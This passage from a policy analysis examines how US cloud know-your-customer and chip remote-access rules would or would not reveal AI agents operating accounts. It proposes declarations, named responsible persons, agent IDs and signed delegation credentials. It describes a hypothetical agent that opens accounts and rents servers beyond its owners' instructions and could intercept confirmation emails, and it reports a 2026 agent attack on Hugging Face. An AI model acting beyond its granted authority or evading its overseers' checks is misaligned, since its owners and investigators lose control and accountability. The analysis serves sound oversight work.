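The form also asks for the number and locations of "the IaaS provider's foreign beneficial owners". Literally, this means foreigners who own the provider, but Commerce may have meant foreigners who own the provider's customers. If so, Marram would add three people to the total for the United Kingdom.

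A provider would have to report a material change in how it verifies customers to Commerce without waiting for the next yearly filing. If it started accepting another company's confirmation of a user's identity, as Cloudflare does with Stripe, it might have to report that change. Commerce could then work out that agents were now able to open accounts there, but it would not know which accounts they had opened.

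The department could ask for the provider's written program, which the provider would have to supply within ten days. It could also assess providers it considered risky and request an audit of their processes. An auditor who tested the process on real accounts might open Marram's file, but would find that the provider had followed every step.

| Fact about Marram | Would the provider know? | Would Commerce learn it from the certification? |
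|---|---|---|
| Marram is a customer | Yes | No, it would only be part of the total |
| Marram's three owners | Yes | At most a number and a country |
| The agent opened the July account | No | No |
| None of the owners knew about the July account | No | No |
| The technicians had handed their decisions to the agent | No | No |
| Which tools the provider uses to detect attacks | Yes | Yes |

Red flags would also stay with the provider in most cases. The bureau only asked whether providers should have to send them to Commerce or another agency. Under the deterrence program, notifying law enforcement is one of several responses a provider could choose.

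### How an investigator would get the records

The identity records are meant for law enforcement. The provider must keep them for at least two years after the account closes or after someone last uses it. The bureau provisionally chose two years so that investigators could still get the records if they later suspected an account of hosting malicious activity. An agent would tend to make the provider keep the records longer, because every login counts as use. If Marram abandoned an account but left its agent running, the provider would have to keep the records for as long as the agent kept logging in, and for two years after that.

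During that time, the provider must protect the records from outsiders and from employees who don't need them. It could still share threat information with other providers, such as a warning about an attack, without handing over its customer files.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought the government would have easier access than this, writing in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that customer data would be available to Commerce on demand. It objected that the Stored Communications Act, the US law on when communications companies may disclose customer data, bars providers from giving the government subscriber details without a subpoena or other legal process.

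CDT was right about the proposed reports on the training of large AI models, which would have sent Commerce the foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses without any legal process. But those reports lost their legal basis when Order 14110 was revoked. For ordinary accounts, the proposal lets Commerce officials ask for a provider's written procedures but gives them no clear power to demand customer files. Its stated purpose is to "facilitate law enforcement requests", which suggests that investigators would still have to go through the usual legal channels.

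Under the Stored Communications Act, an investigator can generally use a subpoena to get a subscriber's name and address, session times, network addresses and means of payment. For the July account, this would give the investigator Marram's name and payment card. Most other customer records require a court order, and the content a customer stores normally requires a warrant.

The agent's instructions might be in a file on one of the six rented servers, on a computer at Marram's office in the UK, or with the company that supplies the AI model. An investigator would need to know that there was an agent before asking for them, and the provider's identity file would contain no record of one. The most likely way to find out would be to call Marram's largest owner, who could explain that she hadn't rented the servers and that her company's software probably had.

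## What changes when a reseller or platform stands between the agent and the cloud?

When an AI agent gets its servers through a reseller or platform, the cloud provider's customer is often that business, and the agent's user may appear only in that business's records. Under the 2024 proposal, American resellers would check their own customers, and American providers would have to ensure that foreign resellers did the same. A payment platform that only confirms who a user is would not be a reseller, so the cloud provider would still have to check the user. None of these checks would record that an agent runs the account.

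A separate Commerce rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires companies to check the businesses behind a direct customer. It applies only to large amounts of advanced computing power, and the test is where those businesses are headquartered.

### The proposal's reseller rules

An American company that resells cloud capacity would count as a provider under the proposal. It would need its own customer identification program (CIP) and would have the same duty to check its foreign customers as the owner of the machines.

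Commerce can't easily impose duties on a reseller in another country, so section 7.303 would work through the American provider that supplies it. The provider would have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers had a written CIP that met the proposal's standards. If Commerce asked for a reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to hand it over. If the provider knew of faults the reseller had not fixed, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

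These duties concern the reseller's procedures. Commerce would receive a description of how the reseller checks people, but the customer files would stay with the reseller. A foreign reseller that let agents sign up and correctly identified the company behind each one would not need to change its procedures.

Section 7.303 lost its stated legal basis along with Order 14110, but the duties of American resellers rest on Order 13984 and would survive.

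### A company that rents out servers

Suppose Marram's agent rents its six summer servers from a hosting company in the Netherlands, which rents them from an American provider. The Dutch company fits the definition of a reseller because it holds its account to supply servers to others, and it is the American provider's customer of record. The provider would verify the Dutch company and its beneficial owners, and the Dutch company would verify Marram and its three owners.

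An investigator who traced an attack to one of the servers would therefore need two sets of records. A US subpoena to the American provider would produce the Dutch company's name. Marram's file would be in the Netherlands, and getting it would take longer because the investigator would generally need cooperation from the Dutch company or help from the Dutch authorities. Without section 7.303, the American provider would still have to verify the Dutch company as an ordinary foreign customer, but no American rule would require anyone to identify Marram, so there might be no file to request.

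If the hosting company were in Texas, it would have to check Marram itself, and a US subpoena could reach its records. Its sale to a foreign company could also bring its own account with the larger provider back under the identity rules. The larger provider would then have to check the Texan company, but it would still know nothing about Marram.

The rule is harder to apply when there is more than one reseller. Section 7.303 requires American providers to make their own foreign resellers check their customers. If the Dutch company sold capacity to a second hosting company in Belgium, it would have to verify the Belgian company as its customer. But the American provider would have no direct contract with the Belgian company, so it is doubtful that anyone would have to make the Belgian company check Marram.

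An agent could turn its user into a reseller. Marram's agent has a budget to keep the websites online, and it might decide to cover some of the cost by renting out idle capacity at night. Whether Marram then becomes a foreign reseller depends on why Marram opened the account. The owners wanted it only for their own websites, but the agent may have planned the rentals from the start, and a court that treats the agent's acts as Marram's might also treat the agent's plan as Marram's. The American provider would have to learn of the rentals before it could ask Marram for a CIP, and Marram's owners might not know about them either.

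### An AI platform that gives agents a sandbox

Many agents work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine where they can write and run code without touching the user's computer. The AI platform usually supplies it. For example, when a user asks for a chart of last year's bookings, the agent starts a sandbox, installs a charting program, draws the chart and shuts the machine down. If the platform rents these machines from a cloud provider, the platform is the customer of record, and the provider has no contract with the user.

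Whether the platform is a reseller depends on whether its user receives an infrastructure product, meaning one on which customers can run software they choose. An agent that can install any program seems to meet that condition for its user, since the proposal treats an agent as a means by which the customer acts. The platform could reply that it sells a finished assistant, that the user never sees the machine, and that the definition excludes finished programs.

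Both arguments are reasonable, and the answer probably depends on the sandbox. One that runs for two minutes with no internet connection is hard to distinguish from the internal workings of any other online program. One that runs for a week, connects to the internet and hosts a public website does what a rented server does, even though the user set it up by describing it in a sentence. The Bureau of Industry and Security read its definition broadly enough to include proxy services, on which the user installs nothing, so it would probably have included the week-long sandbox.

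If the definition covers the sandboxes, an American platform would be a provider and have to check its foreign users. The proposal covers free and trial offerings, so the duty would extend to people who have given the platform only an email address. A foreign platform that rented machines from an American provider would be a foreign reseller and need a CIP under section 7.303. If the definition does not cover the sandboxes, the cloud provider would have to check only the platform's identity. If that platform and its owners were American, the rules would not require a full identity check on anybody.

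Unlike the other businesses in these examples, the AI platform knows that software operates every sandbox, because it built the agents. It can also usually tell which user gave each agent its task. The cloud provider sees a single account in which thousands of machines start and stop. If one agent began to scan other companies' networks, the provider could trace the activity to the platform but would need the platform's logs to identify the user. The proposal would require the platform to keep names, addresses and payment details for its foreign users, but not to record which sandbox belonged to which user. A platform that bills for computing time would have reason to record that anyway.

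### A payment platform that vouches for its user

In the Cloudflare and Stripe protocol, Stripe confirms who the signed-in user is and Cloudflare opens the account. Stripe is not a reseller, because it does not hold the Cloudflare account or supply servers. Marram is Cloudflare's customer, and Cloudflare would have to verify the company and its owners.

Stripe's confirmation could be part of that check, since a message from a company that already knows the customer is a plausible way to verify the customer without documents. But it covers much less than the proposal's minimum list, so the platform would have to send the rest or the provider would have to ask the customer for it.

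Another question is who is to blame if the platform is wrong. The American bank rule addresses this by letting a bank rely on another financial institution's check of a customer they share. The reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must have a federal regulator, run its own anti-money-laundering program, and certify every year, under a contract, that it is doing the checks. The proposal's verification provisions do not seem to include anything similar for payment platforms. A provider that relied on one would remain responsible for its own "reasonable belief" about who the customer is.

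A mistake in a shared check also affects every provider that relies on it. If a thief took over the Stripe login of Marram's largest owner and gave it to an agent, the agent could open accounts with every participating provider, and each would believe it was dealing with Marram. If each provider ran its own checks, at least one might telephone to confirm who was opening the account.

If a company that sells a coding agent takes Stripe's place in the protocol, its status depends on who holds the account, even though the agent's work could look identical either way. If the user holds the account, the company has only introduced the user to the cloud provider. If the company holds the account in its own name, pays the bill and gives the user access, it is supplying cloud services to a third party.

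| Intermediary | Cloud provider's customer of record | Whose identity someone would check | Would anyone know an agent is operating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company renting out servers | The renting company | The renting company, by the provider; Marram, by the renting company (this duty lost its stated basis) | Probably not |
| American company renting out servers | The renting company | Marram, by the renting company | Probably not |
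| AI platform whose sandboxes count as infrastructure | The platform | The platform's foreign users, by the platform | Yes, the platform |
| AI platform whose sandboxes do not count | The platform | The platform only, and only if it is foreign or has foreign owners | Yes, the platform |
| Payment platform that confirms identity | Marram | Marram, by the cloud provider | Possibly the payment platform |

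### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since written a stricter duty to find out who is behind a customer, though for a different purpose. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "AI" because a recent executive order changed the term.

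The rule closes a route around the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as the restrictions tightened. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in a neighboring country. An October 2023 rule had banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting out their computing power counted.

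In its press release, BIS (2026) said the new rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government had been divided over issuing the rule. The rule also ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, and requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this license requirement if the exporter files monthly reports.

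### When a supplier needs a license

A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and servers if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are for use in a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to or for a company headquartered in a restricted country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The restricted countries are Macau and more than twenty countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

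Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rule by declining to draw an obvious conclusion.

The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to restricted companies separate from the rest.

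Katten advises data center operators to track the computing power they allot to each customer group, which implies a separate total for each group. Morrison Foerster refers to the computing power a data center supplies to restricted "companies", which could mean one total for all of them. An agent can open many small accounts quickly, so the difference would matter if a restricted company used agents to rent capacity through a dozen apparently unrelated firms. A single total for each data center would be harder to evade, but the operator would have to know where even its smallest customers were based.

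The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data center that served only Norwegian customers later begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the data center's owner or operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original sale. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient of this in writing.

### How many chips the threshold represents

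BIS's performance measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A total score of 12 million is therefore equal to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's similar figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

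Reaching the threshold takes fewer chips if they are newer. The rows below for newer chips are estimates that apply the same calculation to Nvidia's advertised speeds, and BIS or Nvidia might rate the chips differently.

| Nvidia chip | Advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second | Approximate score per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 990 (16-bit) | 15,800 | 760 |
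| B200 | 2,250 (16-bit) | 36,000 | 330 |
| Rubin, using its speed for training models | 35,000 (4-bit) | 140,000 | 86 |
| Rubin, using its speed for running models | 50,000 (4-bit) | 200,000 | 60 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so a customer could cross the threshold with one or two racks. Because the threshold is fixed while chips improve, a rule that covered only large clusters of H100s will cover smaller and smaller installations unless BIS raises the threshold.

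Even so, most accounts run by agents are far below the threshold. At an illustrative price of two dollars per chip per hour, 750 H100s would cost 1,500 dollars an hour, which is most of what Marram's agent is allowed to spend in a month. The agent's web servers would not count toward the threshold because they contain no advanced AI chips.

The rule also excludes many accounts because of where the chips are. It controls exports and transfers abroad, and BIS presents it as a rule about overseas data centers. Chips that stay in the United States have not been exported, so a foreign customer renting them would seem to fall outside § 744.24. The dormant cloud proposal would have required providers to identify that customer, but not its agent.

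### Looking behind the direct customer

Suppose an American supplier wants to sell several thousand H200s to a data center in Norway. The data center will rent 1,000 of them to a company in Singapore that trains AI models for clients, the largest of which is in Shanghai.

The supplier first has to find out who will use the chips. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data center's records of its customer checks. Those records would show a company in Singapore with a Singaporean parent, which is not restricted.

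The supplier has to check further, because the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company. According to Katten, this includes a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in the training or provides the company with models. The Singaporean company's work for its Shanghai client is therefore covered even if nobody in China logs in. One thousand H200s exceed the threshold, so the supplier needs a license if it knows, or thinks it highly probable, that the chips will be used this way.

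Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises suppliers and operators that they may need to know about their customers' customers, and warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to that information. Katten recommends new contract terms that ban use and resale by restricted companies and let the operator audit a customer and suspend its service.

BIS had already used know-your-customer checks to control remote access earlier in the year. Its 15 January rule on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) made it a condition that the final recipient run "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule applies a similar idea to data centers around the world.

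Suppliers must collect more ownership information than the licensing test uses. If a Chinese investor owned 30 percent of the Singaporean company, the records should show it, but the stake alone would not make the company's ultimate parent Chinese. Jones Day describes the test more broadly, as also covering companies that people in restricted countries own or control. In the summary published with the rule, BIS refers to headquarters and ultimate parents when it describes who is restricted, and to ownership and control when it describes what suppliers must investigate.

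### When a data center refuses to answer

If a data center refuses to identify its customers, perhaps because it has promised them confidentiality, the refusal is a warning sign, which export lawyers call a red flag. The supplier has to resolve it before shipping. According to Katten, a supplier that doesn't is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The same applies if the data center is willing to answer but doesn't have the information.

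This gives each business in the chain a reason to question the next one, without the United States having to send an official to Norway. The Norwegian data center needs the chips, so it has to ask the Singaporean company about its clients, and the Singaporean company has to answer if it wants the capacity.

The 2024 proposal would create a weaker version of this pressure, because customers a provider could not verify and foreign resellers that did not fix their programs would eventually lose service. Marram would not lose service on either ground, because it can answer every question about who it is.

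### The 90-day transition

Some data centers were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Otherwise, according to the rule's preamble, they "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

BIS reviews the applications case by case. Applying may be risky, because BIS says the October 2023 rule already banned much of this business. Katten reports that BIS applies an older restriction to data center capacity if a restricted company buys it or remotely uses more than half of it. An operator that describes its current contracts in a license application could therefore be admitting to a past violation. BIS encourages companies in this position to disclose voluntarily, and Katten recommends speaking to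 a lawyer first. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data center deals significant but contestable.

WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the power to control services, because BIS earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. A court that found BIS lacked this power could strike down the part of the rule that applies to data centers after delivery and leave its ordinary control over chip shipments intact.

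### What the rule would reveal about an agent

The remote access rule would not distinguish an agent from an employee. If the Singaporean company put an agent in charge of renting chips and training models, the supplier would ask the same questions about headquarters, owners and clients, and the answers would not change. BIS did not make the account's operator part of the test. (The rule itself uses "operator" for the company that runs the data center.)

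Even a headquarters test could be difficult to apply to companies without human managers. A company usually has its headquarters where its senior staff make decisions, and a company that leaves its decisions to software may have only a registered address. The two Delaware companies that own each other, described earlier, would have no ultimate parent. Ownership records would not show whether somebody in a restricted country wrote the instructions for the companies' agent. The supplier might find out by asking who the companies were training models for, but it would have to rely on an honest answer.

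The rule considers how computing power is used in one case. It exempts power used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products in online shops or posts on social media. A supplier that relies on the exemption must file information with BIS about the customer, the amount of computing power and the supplier's own checks. Katten notes that the exemption conflicts with the preamble, which suggests that operators serving these systems also need a license after 90 days.

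The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, software or other new content, so a data center could not claim it for chips that run AI agents that write messages and code. BIS has thus made a legal distinction between AI systems based on what they produce, and companies claiming the exemption must report which kind a large customer runs. BIS made the distinction to protect online shops from a chip rule. A company running ten thousand agents on rented H200s would have to explain who its parent was and whom it served, but would not have to file anything about the agents.

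## Could the rules require agents to be declared?

Commerce could add a duty to declare AI agents to its dormant proposal, but declarations would mostly come from firms with no reason to conceal their agents. Investigators would benefit more from having a named person who is responsible for the agent and regularly confirms this. A signed credential could stop an agent from opening an account without its user's permission. None of these measures would reliably expose a customer who wanted to conceal an agent.

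Order 13984 lets Commerce decide which records providers keep about foreign customers, and Commerce could require them to record who or what operates each account. Providers could object that an agent has no legal identity to verify. Commerce would probably have to ask for comments again, because the 2024 proposal did not mention agents operating accounts, and the public must be able to anticipate a final rule from the proposal. The new duties would apply only to customers that are foreign or have a foreign beneficial owner, unless Commerce also ended the exemption for American customers.

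### Four possible entries in Marram's file

In July, Marram's agent opened an account and rented six servers without any of the company's three owners knowing. The 2024 proposal would have put the company, its owners and its payment details on file. Any one of four additions to the proposal would also put information about the agent on file.

| Addition | Entry for the July account | What an investigator could do with it |
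|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A dated statement that an AI agent operates the account | Ask Marram for the agent's instructions and logs at once |
| Named person | The largest owner's name and number, and the date she last confirmed that she answers for the agent | Call someone who has agreed to explain what the agent does |
| Agent identifier | A unique code for the agent and the name of the company that runs it | Look for the same agent in other accounts and at other providers |
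| Delegation credential | A signed record of what the largest owner allowed the agent to do | See whether the agent had permission to open the account |

### A declaration that an agent operates the account

The simplest addition is a question on the sign-up form asking whether an AI agent will operate the account. In July, Marram's agent would have had to answer it, since nobody else took part. An honest answer would give the provider information that no other item on the proposal's list reliably supplies.

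Commerce would first need to define what counts as operating an account. The proposal's definition of an "AI system" would be too broad, because a company whose security program uses machine learning to block odd logins might have to declare that an AI agent operates its account. A narrower test would be whether software chooses what to do in the account without a person approving each action. That would exclude a script that copies the same files every night.

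Even the narrower question is hard to answer when a company hands control to an agent gradually. While Marram's technicians approved every repair, the answer was no. It was arguably yes once they let the agent install updates by itself, and certainly yes after the last technician moved to customer service. No single event prompted anyone to revisit the form. The provider could ask again at its next periodic check of the customer's details, but that might be years away.

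### A named person who answers for the agent

The closest precedent in banking is the standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains that member countries put FATF's 40 recommendations into effect through their own laws. Besides identifying the customer and its beneficial owners, the standard expects a bank to identify anyone who claims to act on the customer's behalf and to verify that the customer has authorized them. If Marram sent a bookkeeper to open a bank account, the bank would want her passport and evidence that the company had sent her.

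The 2024 proposal covers signatories only when ordinary verification fails. A duty modeled on FATF's would have required the cloud provider to ask in July who was acting for Marram. Marram's agent was a program, which has no identity documents to check. Commerce would therefore have to adapt the standard to require providers to verify the agent's authority and identify the person who granted it.

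*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work with other companies' agents, recommends a similar arrangement, in which companies assign accountability to particular roles in advance instead of looking for one decisive actor after something goes wrong. This would be useful in a case like Marram's, where the largest owner signed in once, all three owners agreed on the budget, and the agent chose the servers. If the servers had caused harm, each owner could plausibly have said that somebody else was watching.

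How often the person must confirm the arrangement matters. The July account closed in September, so a confirmation every six months might have missed it. A monthly email would have arrived in time, but Marram's agent reads the company's mail and could have replied. The request has to reach the person in a way the agent can't intercept, such as a phone call or a prompt on the owner's own phone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in, cites the foundation's 2020 technical specification for such prompts. In this "backchannel" authentication, software starts a request in one place and the person approves it on a separate device.

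A company could still name a junior employee who knows nothing, or pay an outsider to be named. Commerce could reduce this by requiring that the named person be able to switch the agent off and change its instructions. For a company that no individual controls, the duty would produce at least one human name, while the beneficial ownership test might produce none. Egan and Heim suggest another way to get names, which is to ask every company for its directors and senior managers, whatever share they own.

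### An identifier for the agent

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed IDs for individual running copies of an AI system, which they call instances. Each ID has a unique string of characters and a set of attributes, which can include the company running the system, the system's safety test results, past incidents and any other AI systems that created the instance. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

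For Marram, the provider would record the same string on the March and July accounts. If the agent had also rented servers from a second provider, the string would appear there too. Existing credentials don't allow this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an API token doesn't identify its holder across different services, and user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's. If Marram's agent had started helper agents to move the websites, their IDs could also link back to it.

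Chan and colleagues usually treat an instance as roughly one chat session. Marram's agent has run for months, remembers earlier work and may switch to a newer AI model whenever its developer releases one. A rule would have to specify whether it is still the same agent after such a change. Otherwise a company could get a new identifier whenever the old one became linked to too many incidents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for persistent identifiers that also distinguish identical copies, so that one helper agent's actions aren't confused with another's.

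An identifier is of little use to an investigator unless it can be traced to someone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this step identity binding, which means authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. Authorized parties might see the name, for example for legal action, while everyone else learns only that a real person is responsible. This would help Marram more with the websites its agent visits than with the cloud provider, which would have the company's name anyway.

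An ID can also mislead. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in a trusted issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections largely protect against alteration, and digital signatures largely protect against forgery. The third attack is harder to prevent, because that requires tying the ID to what the agent sends. If a thief attached the ID of Marram's agent to another agent and used it to attack a hospital, the record would be worse than none, because it would lead investigators to a holiday cottage company.

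Another difficulty is who would issue the IDs. An AI company can give an ID to each agent it runs for its users, but users can also run AI systems themselves, including on rented cloud servers. If Marram downloaded a free model and ran it on its own machine, no AI company would be involved, and Marram would be vouching for itself. An attacker would probably choose that arrangement. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems could have a large impact, such as in financial transactions.

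### A signed credential for what the agent may do

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a credential that would let a service check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and digital signatures. The framework builds on OAuth, which Cloudflare already uses when an agent needs access to an existing account, and on OpenID Connect, which lets one service confirm to another who has signed in.

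A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anybody with the published key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. With ordinary signature methods, Marram's credential could work like this:

1. **Issue.** The largest owner signs in to an identity service, such as a payment platform or Marram's own login system. She selects the agent and enters its permissions: rent servers for the company's websites, spend up to 1,500 pounds a month, stop on 31 December. The service puts these in a short file with the agent's identifier and published key, and signs the file.
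2. **Present.** In July, the agent asks a provider for an account and attaches the file. It also signs the request with its own secret key, so a thief who had copied only the file could not use it.
3. **Check.** The provider's software confirms the identity service's signature and then the agent's. It compares the request with the permissions and the end date, checks that the owner hasn't cancelled the credential, and stores the result.
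4. **Revoke.** If the owner changes her mind, she cancels the credential with the identity service, which adds it to a list that providers consult. The service can also issue credentials that last only a few hours and refuse to renew them.

The owner would have had to decide in step 1 whether the agent could open new accounts, which Marram's standing instructions did not cover. If she had said no, the provider's software would have refused the July request. If she had said yes, the account would have opened with a record of her permission. Either result would follow from her earlier decision, without anyone at the provider having to notice anything.

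The credential would control spending less well, because each provider sees only its own bills. An agent that showed the same credential to three providers could spend 4,500 pounds a month. Cancelling the credential could also have less effect than the owner expects. By August the July account would have its own API token, which would keep working unless the provider had tied it to the credential.

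The login behind the signature would determine how much the provider learned about the person. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account, a stronger digital identity or a user account within an organization. An agent that already had the owner's login could issue itself a credential, so the identity service would need to confirm each new credential on the owner's phone.

The technology is also unfinished. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, services that use OAuth without modification have two bad options. The agent can reuse the user's token, which makes it look like the user, or hold a permanent key with broad powers.

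Chains of agents are harder still. Suppose Marram's agent hired a specialist agent to move a database, and the specialist hired another to test it. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that would let every service along the chain trace the permission back to Marram's owner. There are several drafts. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), a single-author proposal, describes an extension that represents and validates such chains. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* cites internet drafts, which are working documents, on agents that act for users and on passing identity from one service to another. If Commerce required one format now, the industry might later drop it. Commerce could instead specify what a provider must be able to verify and leave the format open.

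### An honest firm, a careless firm and one that conceals

The four additions would work very differently for an honest firm, a careless one and a concealing one. The honest firm is Marram with owners who answer every question truthfully. The careless firm is Marram after the handover, when nobody reads the agent's summaries. The concealing firm rents servers to break into other companies and wants to hide that an agent does the work.

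| Addition | Honest firm | Careless firm | Concealing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Yes, with the right date | Blank, or still "no" from before the handover | No |
| Named person | An owner who knows the agent | A technician who has left | A paid stand-in or a stolen identity |
| Agent identifier | Present and correct | Present if the AI company attaches it automatically | Missing, or copied from another agent |
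| Delegation credential | Limits that match the instructions | Broad permissions that nobody has reviewed | None, because the agent uses a person's login |

The careless firm would gain most from measures that don't depend on its memory. An AI company can attach identifiers without asking Marram to do anything. If a credential expires in December, somebody has to review the permissions or the agent can no longer open accounts. Similarly, if the provider regularly asks for confirmation, it finds out that the technician has left when he doesn't answer.

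A firm that wants to hide its use of an agent can simply answer "no" when asked to declare one. It can prove that a person was present at a given moment, for instance with a face scan, but it can hardly prove that no agent will use the account afterwards, so the provider would have to detect a false answer itself.

Declarations would make false alarms an even larger share of a detector's flags. In the earlier example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 10,000 of them run by agents, and a detector that is right 95 percent of the time, so about 16 percent of its flags are correct. If 9,000 of those agents were declared and the provider scanned only the remaining 991,000 accounts, the detector would correctly flag 950 undeclared agents and wrongly flag 49,500 other accounts. Only about 2 percent of the flags would be correct, so employees would have to examine around 53 accounts to find one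 undeclared agent. Each correct flag would be more useful than before because it would reveal a missing or false declaration, but few providers would pay for the search.

### What penalties and defaults could change

Under the proposal, a violation could bring a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. However, the listed violations mostly concern providers that fail to run or certify their programs. The proposal also bans false statements to Commerce, made directly or through someone else, but a customer's answer on a sign-up form would normally stay with the provider. To punish false declarations, Commerce would be wise to prohibit them explicitly.

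Such a penalty would give careless firms with something to lose a reason to check their answers, but it would hardly deter people who already risk prison for hacking. It could still help prosecutors, who would find it easier to prove that someone gave a false answer than who launched an attack. American banking law has a comparable offense. Banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars in a day, and when customers began splitting deposits to stay below the limit, Congress made the splitting a crime. For a foreign company with no assets in the United States, though, the practical penalty would be losing the account.

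Penalties on providers have a mixed history. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported.

A provider's default treatment of accounts it has no confirmed information about could affect some customers that penalties don't. Chan and colleagues suggested that services handling financial transactions could limit the rate of requests from AI systems that show no ID, while still letting them in. A cloud provider could similarly limit new accounts to two servers until a named person confirms by phone who operates the account. Marram's agent would have reached that limit in July, when it asked for six. A firm that falsely claimed to have no agent would reach it too,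 because the limit would apply until the operator was confirmed, whatever the firm had declared. The firm could spread its servers over several accounts, but it would then need a convincing identity for each.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips uses a stricter default. As Katten notes, a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data center won't provide information about its customers. Commerce could likewise tell providers to treat an account as agent-operated if the customer won't say who operates it. This would also burden customers that don't use agents, such as a hospital that needs 50 servers overnight to recover from an outage and can't reach the person on file.

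### The case against any declaration

Commerce may not need to do any of this, because the account holder is already responsible. Contract law would usually attribute the July account to Marram, and AWS's terms make customers responsible for whatever their agents create. An investigator who finds the company can demand an explanation regardless of whether an employee or an agent rented the servers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) partly agrees, arguing that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use many of the same accounts and networks and leave much of the same data, and that human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons agents are.

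A declaration would also become less informative as agents spread. A "yes" would distinguish an account from nearly all others if 1 percent of accounts had an agent, but from only a tenth of them if 90 percent did. Companies would probably start declaring agents on every account to be safe, which would make the answer useless even sooner.

This objection is strong against the declaration but weaker against the other additions. A named person would be more useful if agents ran most accounts, because fewer employees would know what the servers were doing. An identifier would still distinguish one agent from another. The claim that liability is enough also assumes that the account holder can explain what happened. Marram's largest owner could tell an investigator that her company's agent had probably rented the servers, but she could not say why without the agent's logs, and an attack might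 continue while she looked for them.

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes tracing agents on request instead of constant disclosure. Its main example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began reconstructing what the agent had done, while OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Each company had part of the evidence. Under the protocol, a victim would submit a request based on an interaction it had observed, and the AI company responsible would quickly match the request to the specific run of the agent.

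For most customers, the protocol would be less intrusive than a declaration, because nobody would have to disclose anything until harm occurred. It would work best when a large AI company runs the agent and keeps good logs. It seems weakest when an attacker runs a free model on rented servers, although its designers want it to cover sophisticated adversaries too. There, the cloud provider's customer file may be the only record with a name in it.

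### Checking only the largest customers

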